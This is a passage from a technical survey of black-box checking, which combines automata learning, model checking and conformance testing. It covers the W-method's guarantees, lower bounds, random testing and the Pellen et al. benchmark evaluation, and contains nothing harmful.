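The monitor is also useful during conformance testing. The tests in step 4 start only after the hypothesis has passed the check, so a run that violates the specification must also differ from what the hypothesis predicts. Without a monitor, the loop would pass the run to the learner as an ordinary difference and would have to find the violation again in a later hypothesis. Similarly, in step 3 the system may violate the requirement with outputs that differ from the predicted ones, and a loop that only compares outputs would classify that counterexample as spurious.

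To measure the monitor's effect, Pellen and colleagues repeated all their experiments with it switched off. Both versions found the same 304 bugs. For each bug, the monitored version needed on average 79% of the queries the other version did. The total number of queries fell by only about 2%, probably because the few bugs that took the most queries dominate the total. For some bugs the monitor increased the number of queries, by up to 25%. Such increases can happen only because the loop checks several requirements at once.

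A monitor detects a violation only if a query happens to contain one, so it cannot replace the model checker. The model checker can combine what the learner observed in separate runs and propose an untried sequence.

### Several requirements, one hypothesis

The hypothesis describes the system and does not depend on the requirement, so the same hypothesis can be checked against any number of requirements. The model checker builds a separate product for each one.

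Suppose the robot has to meet two more requirements. One is that it never moves in the step right after a "clear", and the other is that it moves only in answer to "go". Without a monitor, the procedure of Pellen and colleagues would treat the two-state hypothesis as follows:

- The obstacle requirement leads to the spurious counterexample o g g. The loop keeps it for later and continues with the next requirement.
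- For the second requirement, the model checker finds g c g, with the predicted outputs "stop, stop, move". The controller confirms it. The tester reports a violation, and the loop removes this requirement from the list.
- The hypothesis satisfies the third requirement.

The learner only now refines the hypothesis with o g g. The loop then confirms the obstacle fault and removes that requirement too, leaving only the third. The loop starts conformance testing only when no requirement on the list leads to a counterexample, real or spurious. Requirements that the system satisfies stay on the list until the end.

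The second violation was real even though the hypothesis still merged states A and C. A hypothesis only needs to be correct along the path to the fault, and this path never enters C.

The requirements affect one another because they share a hypothesis. A spurious counterexample for one requirement can reveal a state that the model checker needs to find a violation of another. When the monitor reports a violation early, the loop removes that requirement and loses any spurious counterexamples it would still have produced, which can delay the discovery of other bugs. Because the loop removes a requirement after its first violation, a second fault that breaks the same requirement appears only after someone has repaired the first and restarted the loop.

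An engineer could instead combine all the requirements in one large automaton that describes everything the system may do. Such an automaton can in principle find most ordering bugs, but the search can be slow, and a violation gives little indication of which rule the system broke. Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues, who also built large automata, therefore recommend trying small, specific ones first. Their procedure also differs in step 3. It starts from a finished model, which may be inaccurate, and tries candidate runs one by one until the system shows the bug or the number of attempts reaches a limit. It uses failed attempts only to filter out false alarms.

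### Why not learn the whole model first?

A simpler alternative is to learn until conformance testing finds no more differences, then run the model checker once. According to Pellen and colleagues, most applications do this, although the original proposal checks every hypothesis. Peled and colleagues had considered this order and concluded that it "can be wasteful", because the tester may reconstruct large parts of the system that have nothing to do with the requirement.

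They also considered the opposite extreme, a search that uses the requirement but learns no model. If the automaton for the forbidden behaviour has m states and the system has at most N, their product has at most mN states, each pairing a system state with an automaton state. A shortest path to a bad pair never visits the same pair twice, so if the system can violate a safety property, some sequence of at most mN inputs will show it. The tester can try sequences of increasing length and skip those that the automaton rules out.

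This helps if the requirement forbids only runs of a particular form, such as one input repeated several times and followed by one of two others, but it helps very little if a forbidden run can begin with any inputs. The search also cannot detect when two sequences have led to the same state, so it may explore the same behaviour many times.

Black-box checking uses both the hypothesis, which shows which sequences seem to lead to the same state, and the requirement, which determines which predictions are worth trying. A conformance test treats every difference between hypothesis and system as equally important, so it might spend a long time on a diagnostic menu in the robot's software that has no effect on the wheels. The model checker would propose a run through that menu only if the hypothesis predicted a forbidden move there.

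The intermediate checks help mainly when the system violates a requirement, and in that case Pellen and colleagues measured far fewer queries. If the system satisfies all its requirements, the loop has to continue until conformance testing finds no more differences between the model and the system, just as it would if the model checker ran only once at the end.

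## What does a verdict guarantee?

A violation that the tester has reproduced on the real system is valid even if the hypothesis is inaccurate. A verdict of no violation is much weaker, because it is only as reliable as the tests that replaced the last equivalence query.

### When the loop finds a violation

A hypothesis can miss most of the system and still lead to a real fault. In the evaluation by Pellen and colleagues, one controller had 3,966 states, but hypotheses averaging 14 states were enough to show that it violated 5 of its 17 requirements.

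The tester still relies on the specification and the adapter being correct. Suppose the robot's adapter outputs "move" whenever the wheel motors draw current. On a slope, the motors also draw current to hold the robot in place, so the tester would record a forbidden move while the robot stands still. An engineer can rule out this mistake by watching the robot during one short run. The opposite mistake, missing a real movement, is harder to notice. If the adapter stops recording too soon after each input and misses a delayed movement, the recorded outputs look harmless and nobody has a reason to re-examine those runs.

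### What the W-method tests

When the loop stops without finding a violation, the model checker has shown that the final hypothesis satisfies the specification on runs of every length. The system also satisfies it if the system and the hypothesis are equivalent. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes equivalence as a strong property, because it means equal outputs on every one of infinitely many input sequences.

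No finite set of tests can establish that much without a further assumption. If the longest test has 50 inputs, for example, the system may behave exactly like the hypothesis for 50 inputs and differently after that (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024, *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*).

The traditional assumption is that the system has at most N states. If the hypothesis has h states, the tester allows for k = N − h extra states. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) calls a test suite k-complete if every system with at most h + k states that passes all the tests is equivalent to the hypothesis.

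M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently showed how to construct such a suite. Their construction is known as the W-method. Every test starts with a reset and then has three parts:

1. A sequence from the transition cover, which contains one access sequence for each state of the hypothesis, plus each of these extended by every single input.
2. Any sequence of up to k inputs, including the empty one.
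3. A separating sequence, which shows which state the system has reached.

The suite contains all combinations of the three parts. *Adaptive Model Checking* (Groce, Peled and Yannakakis) describes the same tests slightly differently, as an access sequence followed by up to k + 1 inputs and a separating sequence.

After its repair, the robot controller now stays in state C when it receives "go" there. The hypothesis has three states, and the access sequences are the empty sequence for A, g for B and o for C. These sequences and their extensions by each of the three inputs form a transition cover of ten sequences: the empty one, g, o, c, g g, g o, g c, o g, o o and o c.

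Here, the single input sequence g g is enough to separate the states. It produces "stop, move" from state A, "move, move" from B and "stop, stop" from C. Some machines have no single sequence that separates all their states, but Lee and Yannakakis point out in *Conformance Testing* that a machine with h states, no two of them equivalent, always has a set of at most h − 1 sequences that together separate them.

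For k = 0 the second part is empty, which leaves ten tests. Three of them are the beginnings of longer tests, so seven runs cover all ten. One of the seven is o g g g. The repaired controller responds with four stops, but the original moved on the last input, so this test would have caught the old fault.

With more extra states the second part grows quickly:

| Extra states k | State bound N | Choices for the second part | Tests, before removing duplicates |
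|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 | 13 | 130 |
| 10 | 13 | 88,573 | 885,730 |

In general, the number of tests is (ph + 1) · w · (1 + p + p² + … + p^k), where w is the number of separating sequences. Each additional state multiplies this number by roughly p.

### Why passing the tests is enough

Suppose the real controller has passed all the tests for some k. It responded to g g in three different ways after the three access sequences, so those sequences lead to three different states. If the controller has at most 3 + k states, it has at most k others. A shortest path from the three known states to any other state passes only through new states and never visits one twice, so it has at most k inputs. The tests therefore reach every state of the controller and try every input in each one.

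We can match each real state with the state that the hypothesis reaches on the same inputs. If two input sequences lead to the same real state, they must also lead to the same hypothesis state. Otherwise the hypothesis would predict two different responses to g g, but the controller, being in the same state both times, would give the same response, so one of the tests would have failed.

The same reasoning applies to the transitions. Each transition produces the predicted output, and the response to g g afterwards shows that it leads to a matching state. The controller and the hypothesis therefore agree step by step on sequences of any length, including those much longer than the longest test.

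The W-method can prove that the learned model is equivalent to the system, which ordinary testing never does, but the proof depends on the assumed bound on the system's number of states. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (2021) also limits the W-method's guarantee to cases where the tester knows the size of the system's automaton.

### Why no method avoids the exponential cost

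If the tester knows the exact number of states, the W-method's tests are reasonably short. According to Lee and Yannakakis, their total length is on the order of ph³, and for some machines no method can do better. The extra states cause the exponential growth. In *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, Yannakakis compares them to a combination lock attached to the known part of the machine. To be sure that no such lock exists, a tester has to try every combination, which accounts for the factor p^k.

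Peled and colleagues prove that every method of black-box checking has the same problem. Suppose a deterministic tester, whose next input depends only on the system's answers so far, must check that the system never deadlocks. The tester is given an upper bound N on the system's number of states.

Suppose a system always accepts every input, and after sending fewer than p^(N−1) inputs the tester concludes that the system cannot deadlock. There are p^(N−1) sequences of N − 1 inputs. Each input the tester sends completes at most one of them, so at least one sequence never occurred.

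If a tester clears a system without trying some sequence of N−1 inputs, a combination lock with N states and that sequence as its combination could have given the same answers, and the tester would wrongly clear it too. Any deterministic tester that is always right therefore needs at least p^(N−1) inputs in the worst case, where p is the number of different inputs the system accepts. For p = 3 and N = 13, this is 531,441, so a wasteful construction is not the main reason for the 885,730 tests in the table.

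Faults are easier to find in most machines than in a lock. Peled and colleagues show that if the next state and output for each state and input are chosen at random, then for almost all of the resulting machines the number of inputs needed to find an existing fault grows only polynomially. This is because a short sequence leads from any state to any other that is reachable from it, and even shorter ones tell two states apart. But to be certain that there is no fault, the tester still needs a number of tests that grows exponentially with k.

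If the tester has no value for N and stops when time runs out, the verdict is conditional. For example, if the robot's controller passes the 130 tests for k = 2, it either satisfies its requirement or has more than five states.

### Faults close to known states

A small change to a program can push it past a five-state bound. Vaandrager and Melse find the long interest in state bounds somewhat surprising, because each additional Boolean variable in a program can double the number of states. If a programmer adds a low-battery flag to the robot, the controller may have six states, and a complete suite then contains 400 tests. With two flags, it may have twelve states and need 295,240 tests. With three flags, it may need about 157 billion tests.

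They therefore propose a different assumption. A fault domain is the set of systems that the tester considers possible. The usual one contains all machines with at most N states. Theirs contains all machines in which every state lies within k inputs of a state that some access sequence reaches. They call a suite that is complete for this domain k-A-complete, where A stands for the set of access sequences and has nothing to do with the robot's state A. (The domain also includes every machine, of whatever size, in which two access sequences lead to equivalent states. The tests easily detect such a machine, because it responds to the separating sequences in the same way both times.)

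The W-method already satisfies this stronger definition, so the tester gets the better guarantee without running more tests. The proof for the robot used the state bound only to show that every state lies within k inputs of the three known ones, so the rest of the proof still works if the tester assumes this directly. The 130 tests for k = 2 then cover controllers with up to 31 states instead of 5. Vaandrager and Melse give the example of a TCP server whose learned model has 55 states and 13 inputs. For k = 2, the new domain includes machines with up to 9,309 states, compared with 57 for the old one.

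Vaandrager and Melse show that three methods that aim for smaller test suites, called H, SPY and SPYH, lose this advantage. In one example, SPYH produces five tests for a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked. These tests detect every faulty turnstile with at most three states. However, a faulty turnstile with five states passes all five tests, even though each of its extra states is only one input away from a known one. The sequence coin, push, coin, push would reveal the fault, but none of the tests begins with it.

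Nobody knows how often real faults lie this close to known states, which Vaandrager and Melse call an important open question. They cite experiments in which Felix Hübner and colleagues inserted faults into a speed monitor and an airbag controller. The W-method's tests were significantly better than random ones, even at finding faults that exceeded the state bound. Pellen and colleagues, however, could not go beyond k = 2 on systems with up to 200 inputs. They suspect that many of the faulty states in their benchmarks lie further than two inputs from any state of the specification. A learned hypothesis usually has many more states than a specification, so it gives the tests more starting points, but the experiments don't show how much this helps.

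### Random tests with a known error rate

Angluin suggested a way to replace equivalence queries that doesn't require a bound on the number of states. The tester chooses a probability distribution over input sequences and draws tests from it independently. If the system and the hypothesis give the same outputs on every test, the tester accepts the hypothesis.

Let ε be the error rate the tester is willing to tolerate and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. At the i-th equivalence query, the tester runs

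(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

tests, rounded up. For ε = δ = 0.01 this is 530 tests at the first query and 1,154 at the tenth. The numbers of states and inputs do not appear in the formula.

If a hypothesis disagrees with the system on more than a fraction ε of the sequences, weighted by their probability, one random test misses the difference with probability below 1 − ε. All q tests miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is at most e^(−εq). With the number of tests given above, this is at most δ/2^i for the i-th query. Over all queries, these risks add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which is δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis the tester finally accepts has an error rate of at most ε.

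*PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) calls such a hypothesis PAC(ε, δ)-correct (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). This guarantee is weaker than the exact identification that L* achieves with a perfect teacher, as *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* points out.

*Bridging the Gap* (2024) applies the idea to Sancus, a security architecture for small embedded processors. The paper combines L# with random sampling, and its theorem guarantees correctness only relative to the distribution the samples come from. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) likewise requires that all tests come from one fixed distribution. Many conformance testers derive their tests from the current hypothesis. This often finds differences sooner, but the distribution changes with each hypothesis, so the tests do not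 establish the bound for a distribution chosen in advance.

In practice, testers often do without either guarantee. Pellen and colleagues used a conformance tester that generates random tests indefinitely. They skipped the final round of tests once the hypothesis was equivalent to the system, arguing that any number of tests at that point would be arbitrary. They could tell when the two were equivalent because they simulated the systems from known models. A tester working with a real black box has no such model and has to choose how many tests to run before stopping.

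### What a small error rate leaves open

An error rate of 1% is an average over the chosen distribution, so a hypothesis can meet that limit and still miss a fault. Suppose the tester draws sequences of ten inputs uniformly at random, and the login server has the fault from the earlier example, which only one such sequence triggers. A hypothesis that lacks the fault then has an error rate of about one in a million, far below the 1% limit. If the tester lowered the limit ε to one in a million, the first equivalence query alone would take about 5.3 million tests.

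An attacker can choose inputs instead of drawing them from the tester's distribution, so one who knows the ten inputs can trigger the fault on every attempt, whatever the value of ε.

The error rate also doesn't measure how serious a difference is. A misspelt diagnostic message and a collision each count as one wrong run. A fleet of robots might complete a million runs within a day, and an error rate of 1% allows ten thousand of them to be wrong.

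For a single safety requirement, learning a model does not improve the guarantee. If the model satisfies the requirement, the system can violate it only on runs where the system and model differ, which make up at most a fraction ε of runs. A tester could get the same bound without a model by running 461 random tests with a runtime monitor and seeing no violation. The model does help the tester find violations that random tests miss, and the tester can later check it against new requirements with the same bound and no further tests.

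### Requirements that something eventually happens

For liveness properties, even a reported violation depends on the state bound. Suppose the login server with the lockout must eventually let in a visitor who keeps sending the right password. The model checker finds a counterexample in the four-state hypothesis: two wrong passwords, followed by the right password forever. The tester cannot run that final loop forever.

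Groce and colleagues solve this by repeating the loop as many times as the system can have states. Suppose the server has at most ten states. The tester enters the wrong password twice and then the right one ten times, and the server refuses each time. This gives eleven moments to compare: one before the first right password and one after each of the ten. With at most ten states, the server must have been in the same state at two of these moments. Because the server is deterministic, entering the right password again will take it through the same states, and it will refuse forever. A server that lifted the lockout after twenty attempts would need at least twenty states to count them.

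According to Peled and colleagues, a tester who has no bound and has repeated the loop r times can conclude only that the system either violates the requirement or has more than r states.

The loop can report a false violation if the assumed bound is too low, and the tester wastes time on repetitions if it is too high. Jeroen Meijer and Jaco van de Pol developed a variant that needs no bound. As Pellen and colleagues note, the tester must be able to check whether two states of the system are equal. The tester can then compare the system's internal state after each repetition and report a violation as soon as a state recurs.

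Some systems offer this ability. Lee and Yannakakis describe "status messages" that reveal a machine's current state, and mention that protocol testers can sometimes read the variables that represent it. But outputs alone don't reveal the state, and Pellen and colleagues object that the variant is "not truly black-box". The variant can also fail to confirm a real violation if no state recurs before the tester gives up.

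### Memory that survives a reset

All these guarantees assume that a reset returns the system to the same state every time. Lee and Yannakakis also state that the system must not change during the experiment. A trained component that keeps learning can break both assumptions.

Suppose the robot recognises obstacles with a neural network that adjusts its weights during operation and saves them to disk. A restart returns the conventional software to its initial state, but the network keeps its weights from the end of the previous query. If the same inputs produce "stop" in one query and "move" in a later one, the learner can report the contradiction. If no query repeats an earlier one, the learner may combine outputs from what are in effect different systems into a hypothesis that describes none of them. An assistant that keeps notes about earlier conversations would cause the same problem.

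Any safety violation the tester observes during such an experiment is still real. But the recorded inputs may not reproduce it, because earlier queries helped cause it.

The tester could treat a restart as an ordinary input and the saved weights as part of the system's state. For machines with an unreliable reset, Lee and Yannakakis describe a randomised method that very probably produces a complete test, of length on the order of pn³ + n⁴ log n for n states. But n would then have to count every set of weights the network can reach.

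Restoring a saved copy of the weights before each query is more practical. This makes the reset reliable, but the verdict then applies only to that copy. The robot no longer matches the copy once it goes back to work and continues to learn.

### Inputs the tester does not control

For the robot's controller, the input "obstacle" was a single signal. If the robot uses a camera and a neural network instead, "obstacle" stands for a huge number of possible images, and the adapter has to choose one.

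If the adapter always sends the same image, the system may well be deterministic, and learning is then straightforward. The state bound also remains valid. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) observes, for machines whose inputs carry data, that a bound for the full system still holds when the tester uses only a finite selection of inputs, because equivalent states stay equivalent. But the proof of equivalence then covers only the selected inputs, so a complete test suite with one photograph of a cardboard box proves nothing about a glass door. If the network had learned to ignore any obstacle with a certain sticker on it, testing would not reveal this at any value of k unless the selection included an image of such an obstacle.

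If the adapter picks a new image each time, the same abstract input can produce different outputs, and a deterministic Mealy machine can no longer describe the system. Lighting, sensor noise and the timing of other programs on the same computer can also make the outputs vary, even with a fixed image. There are learning methods for systems with random behaviour, but they lead to statements about probabilities.

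### An unknown number of states

When a system contains a learned component, whether anyone can justify a value for N depends on whether that component has memory. A network adds no states of its own if its weights stay fixed and its output depends only on its current input. The states then all belong to the surrounding software and the machine it controls, and an engineer may be able to put an upper limit on their number. This requires knowledge of the design, so N no longer comes from outside observation.

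If a network carries information from one step to the next, a single 32-bit number in its memory can take about 4.3 billion values. A bound on the number of states based on this figure is valid but useless, because the number of tests grows exponentially with the bound. The network may use far fewer states in practice, or behave like a small machine with respect to one requirement, but a tester cannot confirm either by observing inputs and outputs. Vaandrager and Melse's alternative does not solve the problem either, because the tester needs some reason to believe that all states lie within a few inputs of the known ones.

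Random sampling needs no value for N, so it can still be used on such networks. It does need a reliable reset, because the tests have to be independent runs of the same system, and a test distribution that resembles actual use. If all the camera images came from one warehouse, the error rate does not apply to a robot in another warehouse.

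## How many queries does it need?

The exponential bounds apply to machines built to defeat a tester, so they give little idea of how long black-box checking takes on ordinary software. For many years there were also few measurements. In one from 2011, cited by Pellen and colleagues, Karl Meinke and Muddassar Sindhu tested a single elevator system and found faults in between 0.003% and 7% of the time they needed to learn the complete model. That range is very wide, and nobody knew whether an elevator was typical. The 2026 evaluation by Pellen and colleagues covers 77 systems and 310 faults, counting each pair of a system and a requirement it violates as one fault.

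### The experiments

Of the 77 simulated systems, 47 implement network protocols. The other 30 come from the 2019 Rigorous Examination of Reactive Systems (RERS) challenge and model controller software from ASML, which builds machines for making computer chips.

Pellen and colleagues used L# as the learner and the tool Hybrid-ADS for conformance testing. Hybrid-ADS's tests resemble those of the W-method, except that the middle part consists of random inputs, ten on average. Because these inputs are random, they repeated every experiment with 50 different seeds.

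For comparison, they ran the usual procedure, which learns the complete model and then runs the model checker once. It used the same learner and conformance tester, with the same settings. Both procedures checked all the requirements for a system together, including those the system satisfies, because a real tester would not know in advance which ones those are.

### When the system violates a requirement

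Learning first and black-box checking can only be compared on systems small enough to learn completely. Of the 65 systems in which black-box checking found a fault, 32 were small enough, and these contain 118 of the 310 faults. Learning first took an average of 251,733 queries to find one of these faults, and black-box checking took 4,047. Black-box checking needed fewer queries on average for each of the 118 faults. Its query count as a percentage of the count for learning first, calculated for each fault and then averaged, is 3%.

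| Systems | Models | Mean number of states | Faults | Queries relative to learning first: mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth Low Energy devices | 8 | 8 | 1 | 12% | 12% |
| SSH servers, older versions | 3 | 42 | 6 | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |
| SSH servers, newer versions | 3 | 34 | 11 | 3% | 12% |
| DTLS clients | 16 | 85 | 66 | 2% | 19% |
| DTLS servers | 17 | 91 | 44 | 5% | 53% |
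| RERS controllers | 30 | 433 | 182 | 3% | 7% |

(The percentages cover only the 118 faults.)

Most of the saving comes from running fewer conformance tests. In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025), an earlier version of the study, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues counted learning and testing queries separately. Black-box checking needed 27.2% of the learning queries but only 1.9% of the testing queries used to learn the complete model. This makes sense, because learning the complete model requires finding every state, and the states still missing near the end are probably the ones that random tests rarely reach.

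The comparison slightly favors black-box checking, which had a runtime monitor while the usual procedure did not. Switching the monitor off barely changed the total number of queries, so the intermediate checks must account for most of the saving. However, the usual procedure could also use a monitor, and the experiments did not test how much of the advantage would then remain.

The usual procedure never finished on the larger systems, but black-box checking still found many faults there. It found 304 of the 310 faults at least once over all 50 seeds, and an average of 278 in a single run, which is the more relevant number for a tester who runs the tool once. All the missed faults were in the RERS controllers, where the experiments had to stop after a fixed number of input steps. Black-box checking found 96% of the RERS faults with all seeds combined, but a single run found only about 150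 of 182 on average, or 82%.

Even so, Pellen and colleagues believe this improves on the best earlier result for these controllers. In 2024, Loes Kruger, Sebastian Junges and Jurriaan Rot left out the seven largest and completely learned 15 of the other 23, but they aimed to learn the models, not to find violations.

The faults in these larger systems also took far more queries. The average over all 304 faults was 274,860, so the 186 faults outside the comparison must have averaged around 450,000, more than a hundred times the 4,047 for the others. The 3% therefore applies only to the easier part of the benchmark.

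Hypotheses had only 17 states on average when the loop found a fault, whereas the complete models have 210. (The first average is over faults and the second over systems, so dividing one by the other gives only a rough idea of how much of a system the loop had to learn.)

### When the system satisfies its requirements

Black-box checking saves very few queries when it finds no violation. Pellen and colleagues compared it with learning the full model first on 43 systems that they could learn completely and that satisfied at least one requirement. Learning first took 121,945 queries on average, and black-box checking took 120,833 to finish. On individual systems, black-box checking took between 26% and 117% as many queries as learning first, with a mean of 92%.

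Spurious counterexamples can reduce the number of conformance tests, but they also change the order in which the learner discovers states, which can increase the number of queries. In five of the six groups of systems, at least one system took more queries with black-box checking than without it.

The experiments left out the last round of conformance tests, which a tester would have to run on a real system. This round would be equally long for both procedures. If it doubled the number of queries needed when learning first, for example, the 92% would become 96%.

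Leaving out the last round has the opposite effect for systems with faults. Someone who learns first would normally run that round before model checking, while black-box checking would already have reported the fault. In the same example, including the round would lower the 3% to 1.5%. A more realistic experiment would therefore probably have shown a larger advantage for black-box checking on faulty systems and a smaller one on correct systems.

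### Queries and input steps

The test generator that worked from the requirements alone found 32 of the 48 faults that black-box checking found. For these 32, the amount of work looks very different depending on what one counts:

| | Black-box checking | Test generator | Ratio of the two averages | Average of the 32 ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries or tests | 216 | 1,358 | 16% | 896% |
| Input steps | 1,212 | 127,137 | 1% | 6% |

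The 896% and 16% figures are both correct, although the first means that black-box checking needed about nine times as many queries as the generator needed tests, and the second means that it needed about a sixth as many.

One reason for the difference is that tests were much longer than queries, averaging about 94 inputs compared with about 6. L# starts with single inputs after a reset and builds up from there, whereas the generator keeps sending inputs until it finds a fault or reaches its limit. If a fault is easy to trigger, the generator may find it in its first or second test, while L# may need dozens of short queries before its hypothesis has enough states to predict it.

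The other reason is that an average of ratios gives every fault the same weight. Suppose black-box checking needs 10% as many queries as the generator for nine of ten faults, but 60 queries for the last one, which the generator finds in 2 tests. The ratio for that fault is 3,000%, which raises the average to 309%. Easy faults like this one dominate the average but have little effect on the ratio of the totals, which depends mostly on the hard faults.

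For each of the 32 faults, black-box checking needed fewer input steps on average than the generator. Steps are the better measure if a reset is quick. If the tester has to restart a device and wait half a minute before every run, the number of queries matters more, and the generator could be faster for easy faults. Pellen and colleagues suggest combining black-box checking with the hW algorithm for systems that are hard to reset, and they expect this to be fairly simple.

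### How representative are the benchmarks?

The simulated systems contain only behaviour that an earlier learner had found. If a real DTLS server has a fault that its learned model lacks, that fault is not among the 310, so failing to find it doesn't lower the success rate. The 98% success rate is therefore likely too optimistic for the real protocol implementations. This objection doesn't apply to the controllers, because their code came from known state machines and researchers could prove that the learned models were correct.

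The controllers have a different weakness. The organisers of the RERS challenge generated the controllers' requirements automatically from the models, whereas the protocols' requirements come from the protocol standards. These artificial requirements account for 182 of the 310 faults, or 59%. An engineer may not want to repair a violation of one of them. It is also unclear whether violations of real requirements are as easy to find, so Pellen and colleagues would like to see more experiments on embedded control software.

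They also used only one learning algorithm and one conformance tester. They are confident that others would lead to the same main conclusions, and this is plausible because the saving is large in all six groups. The exact percentages would probably change.

### From queries to hours

Simulation was necessary because real systems respond slowly. Pellen and colleagues report that Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues needed two days to learn a model of one real SSH server, and that about half of this time went into testing the final hypothesis. Learning an SSH model in simulation takes about 40 seconds. All the experiments in the evaluation took about six days in total, and Pellen and colleagues estimate that they would take decades on real implementations.

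For the newer SSH servers, black-box checking needed 3% of the queries on average to find faults. If every query takes equally long, that is about 43 minutes of the first day. Either procedure would still take roughly the full two days for a server that satisfies all the requirements.

The additional computation hardly matters compared with the queries. Model checking took 9% of the running time in the simulations, where queries take almost no time. On a real server, the queries would take about 2,000 times as long, but model checking would take no longer.

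### Reusing a model after an update

Testers can save queries if they already have a model of an earlier version of the system. Adaptive model checking, a method from Groce and colleagues, first runs the model checker on the old model, which takes no queries, and then tries any counterexample on the new version. If the new version also violates the property, the tester can report the violation before any learning.

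Otherwise the learner starts work, filling its initial table with the old model's access sequences as prefixes, its separating sequences as suffixes, or both. It also adds the beginnings of any spurious counterexample as prefixes. The table's outputs all still come from the new version, so an outdated model may waste queries but can't introduce false outputs.

Groce and colleagues prove that if the old model is still accurate, either its access sequences or its separating sequences are enough for the learner to recover the whole machine without conformance tests. For example, the robot controller's access sequences are the empty sequence, g and o, and its separating sequence is g g.

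Suppose the learner begins with the three access sequences and only single inputs as suffixes. The empty prefix and o have equal rows. When the learner appends g to both, the rows differ, because another "go" moves the robot after g but not after o g. The table is therefore inconsistent, so the learner adds the suffix g g. If it begins with the suffix g g instead, the rows for g and o match no upper row, so it moves both up. Either way it finds all three states, whereas it needed a spurious counterexample to find the third when it started from nothing.

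After an update, the saving depends on what has changed. A transition that now leads to a different existing state, as in the robot's repair, is usually easy to learn. The old suffix g g produces "stop, stop" after o g, just as it does after o, so the learner identifies the new target immediately. It also detects quickly if a transition has disappeared.

New states are harder because the old separating sequences may not distinguish them from existing states. If the robot gets a low-battery mode that responds to g g like one of the old states, the learner merges the two until a counterexample separates them.

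In the worst case that Groce and colleagues describe, the system works exactly as before but now requires a security code first. None of the old access sequences reach the same states anymore, and the code acts as a combination lock in front of the whole system.

They tested the method on a protocol that keeps the memory caches of several processors consistent. There were two versions of it, one with 529 states and one with 136, and two requirements that both versions violated. The times are in seconds, on a computer with 250 MHz processors:

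| States | Requirement | No old model | Old access sequences | Old separating sequences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 529 | first | 1,234 | 423 | 682 | 195 |
| 529 | second | 934 | 424 | 674 | 198 |
| 136 | first | 913 | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| 136 | second | 13,917 | 14 | 14 | 7 |

The paper's text gives a slowdown of 2.2 to 100 times for black-box checking without an old model, but the ratios in this table range from 1.4 to nearly 2,000. With so few cases and such a wide range, the results show that an old model can help a great deal, but not how much help to expect. Groce and colleagues also measured time, not queries. They created an outdated model by altering the original without changing the number of states, so the experiments give little evidence about updates that add states, which their own analysis identifies as the harder case.

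The old model also led to longer counterexamples. In the larger system, black-box checking from scratch found counterexamples of 90 and 113 inputs, while the adaptive method returned ones of 211 and 539. Checking from scratch begins with small hypotheses, which tend to reveal short violations that are easier for an engineer to understand. Groce and colleagues conclude that starting from scratch can be the better choice if a short run is enough to show the fault, and that the old model is more useful after a simple change.

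Systems often change faster than anyone can learn their models from scratch, so *Tree-Based Adaptive Model Learning* (2022) presents an incremental learning algorithm for evolving systems.

Other knowledge about a system can save tests. For example, when some inputs receive messages from a queue, Groce and colleagues track the number of messages in it and skip every test that would try to receive from an empty queue.

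### Learning only the unknown component

Sometimes engineers have an exact model of all but one component of a system. The motor controllers with a single learned block are roughly like this, although a learned block may not behave like a small state machine. *Grey-Box Checking* (Elkind, Genest and colleagues, 2006) studies how much the known part, called the white box, helps when the rest is a black box.

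If the tester can run the unknown components separately, the usual loop needs only a small change. The learner builds a hypothesis for each unknown component, and the model checker combines these hypotheses with the models of the known components. When it finds a counterexample, the tester splits it into the steps that concern each unknown component and runs each part on that component. The violation is real if every component can perform its part. If a component cannot, its hypothesis is wrong, and the learner refines only that hypothesis.

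Elkind and colleagues illustrate this with a system that collects data. A command unit requests data from a sensor, which sends the data to an interface, and only the interface is known. The system must always perform a "resume" between a "pause" and the next "send". The initial model allows the unknown components to do anything at any time, so the model checker finds a violation that begins with an error from the sensor. But the real sensor does nothing until it receives a request, so the counterexample is spurious. The learner gives the sensor a second state, which removes the violation from the combined model. Conformance testing then finds that the sensor can report an error after a request, and the loop continues.

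The task is much harder if the tester can only run the components together, for example because they are on the same chip. If the unknown component has at most N states and the known component has M, the combined system can have up to MN states.

Two possible versions of the unknown component may differ only on very long runs. Suppose the known component repeats a cycle of 5 steps and the unknown one a cycle of 7, and a certain action is possible only when both are at the last step of their cycles. This first happens after 34 steps, so no run of fewer than 35 inputs can show whether the unknown component ever allows the action. In general, Elkind and colleagues show that the tester may need runs of MN inputs. Trying all sequences up to this length would take more than p^(MN) tests.

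The tester can avoid this by working through all possible machines with at most N states. If two candidates would behave differently alongside the known component, they differ on some run of fewer than 2MN inputs. The tester can compute this run without querying the system, and trying it once on the system rules out at least one of the two. There are roughly N^(pN) candidates, so the tester needs at most about that many tests. The size of the known component affects only the length of each test.

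For an unknown component with three states and three inputs, the dominant terms are as follows:

| What the tester does | Dominant term | M = 4 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the unknown component separately | p^N | 27 | 27 |
| Runs both together, using the known model | N^(pN) | 19,683 | 19,683 |
| Treats the whole system as unknown | p^(MN) | 531,441 | about 206 trillion |

The known model does not always help. With M = 2, the last row would be only 729, so the tester would do better to ignore the known model. Elkind and colleagues also prove that the number of tests in the middle row can't be reduced much in the worst case. For some systems, that number must grow exponentially with the product of N and p.

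Working through every candidate is practical only for the smallest components, so Elkind and colleagues combined it with L* and conformance testing. They also skipped tests that differ from another test only in the order of independent actions. In the data system, for example, a request to the sensor and a "send" by the interface don't affect each other, so testing one order is enough.

They measured how many tests it took to learn a complete system, without checking a requirement. One example was a 48-state version of the cache protocol in which the known and unknown parts were about the same size:

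| Method | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| W-method | 46 million | 190 minutes |
| W-method without redundant orders | 25 million | 75 minutes |
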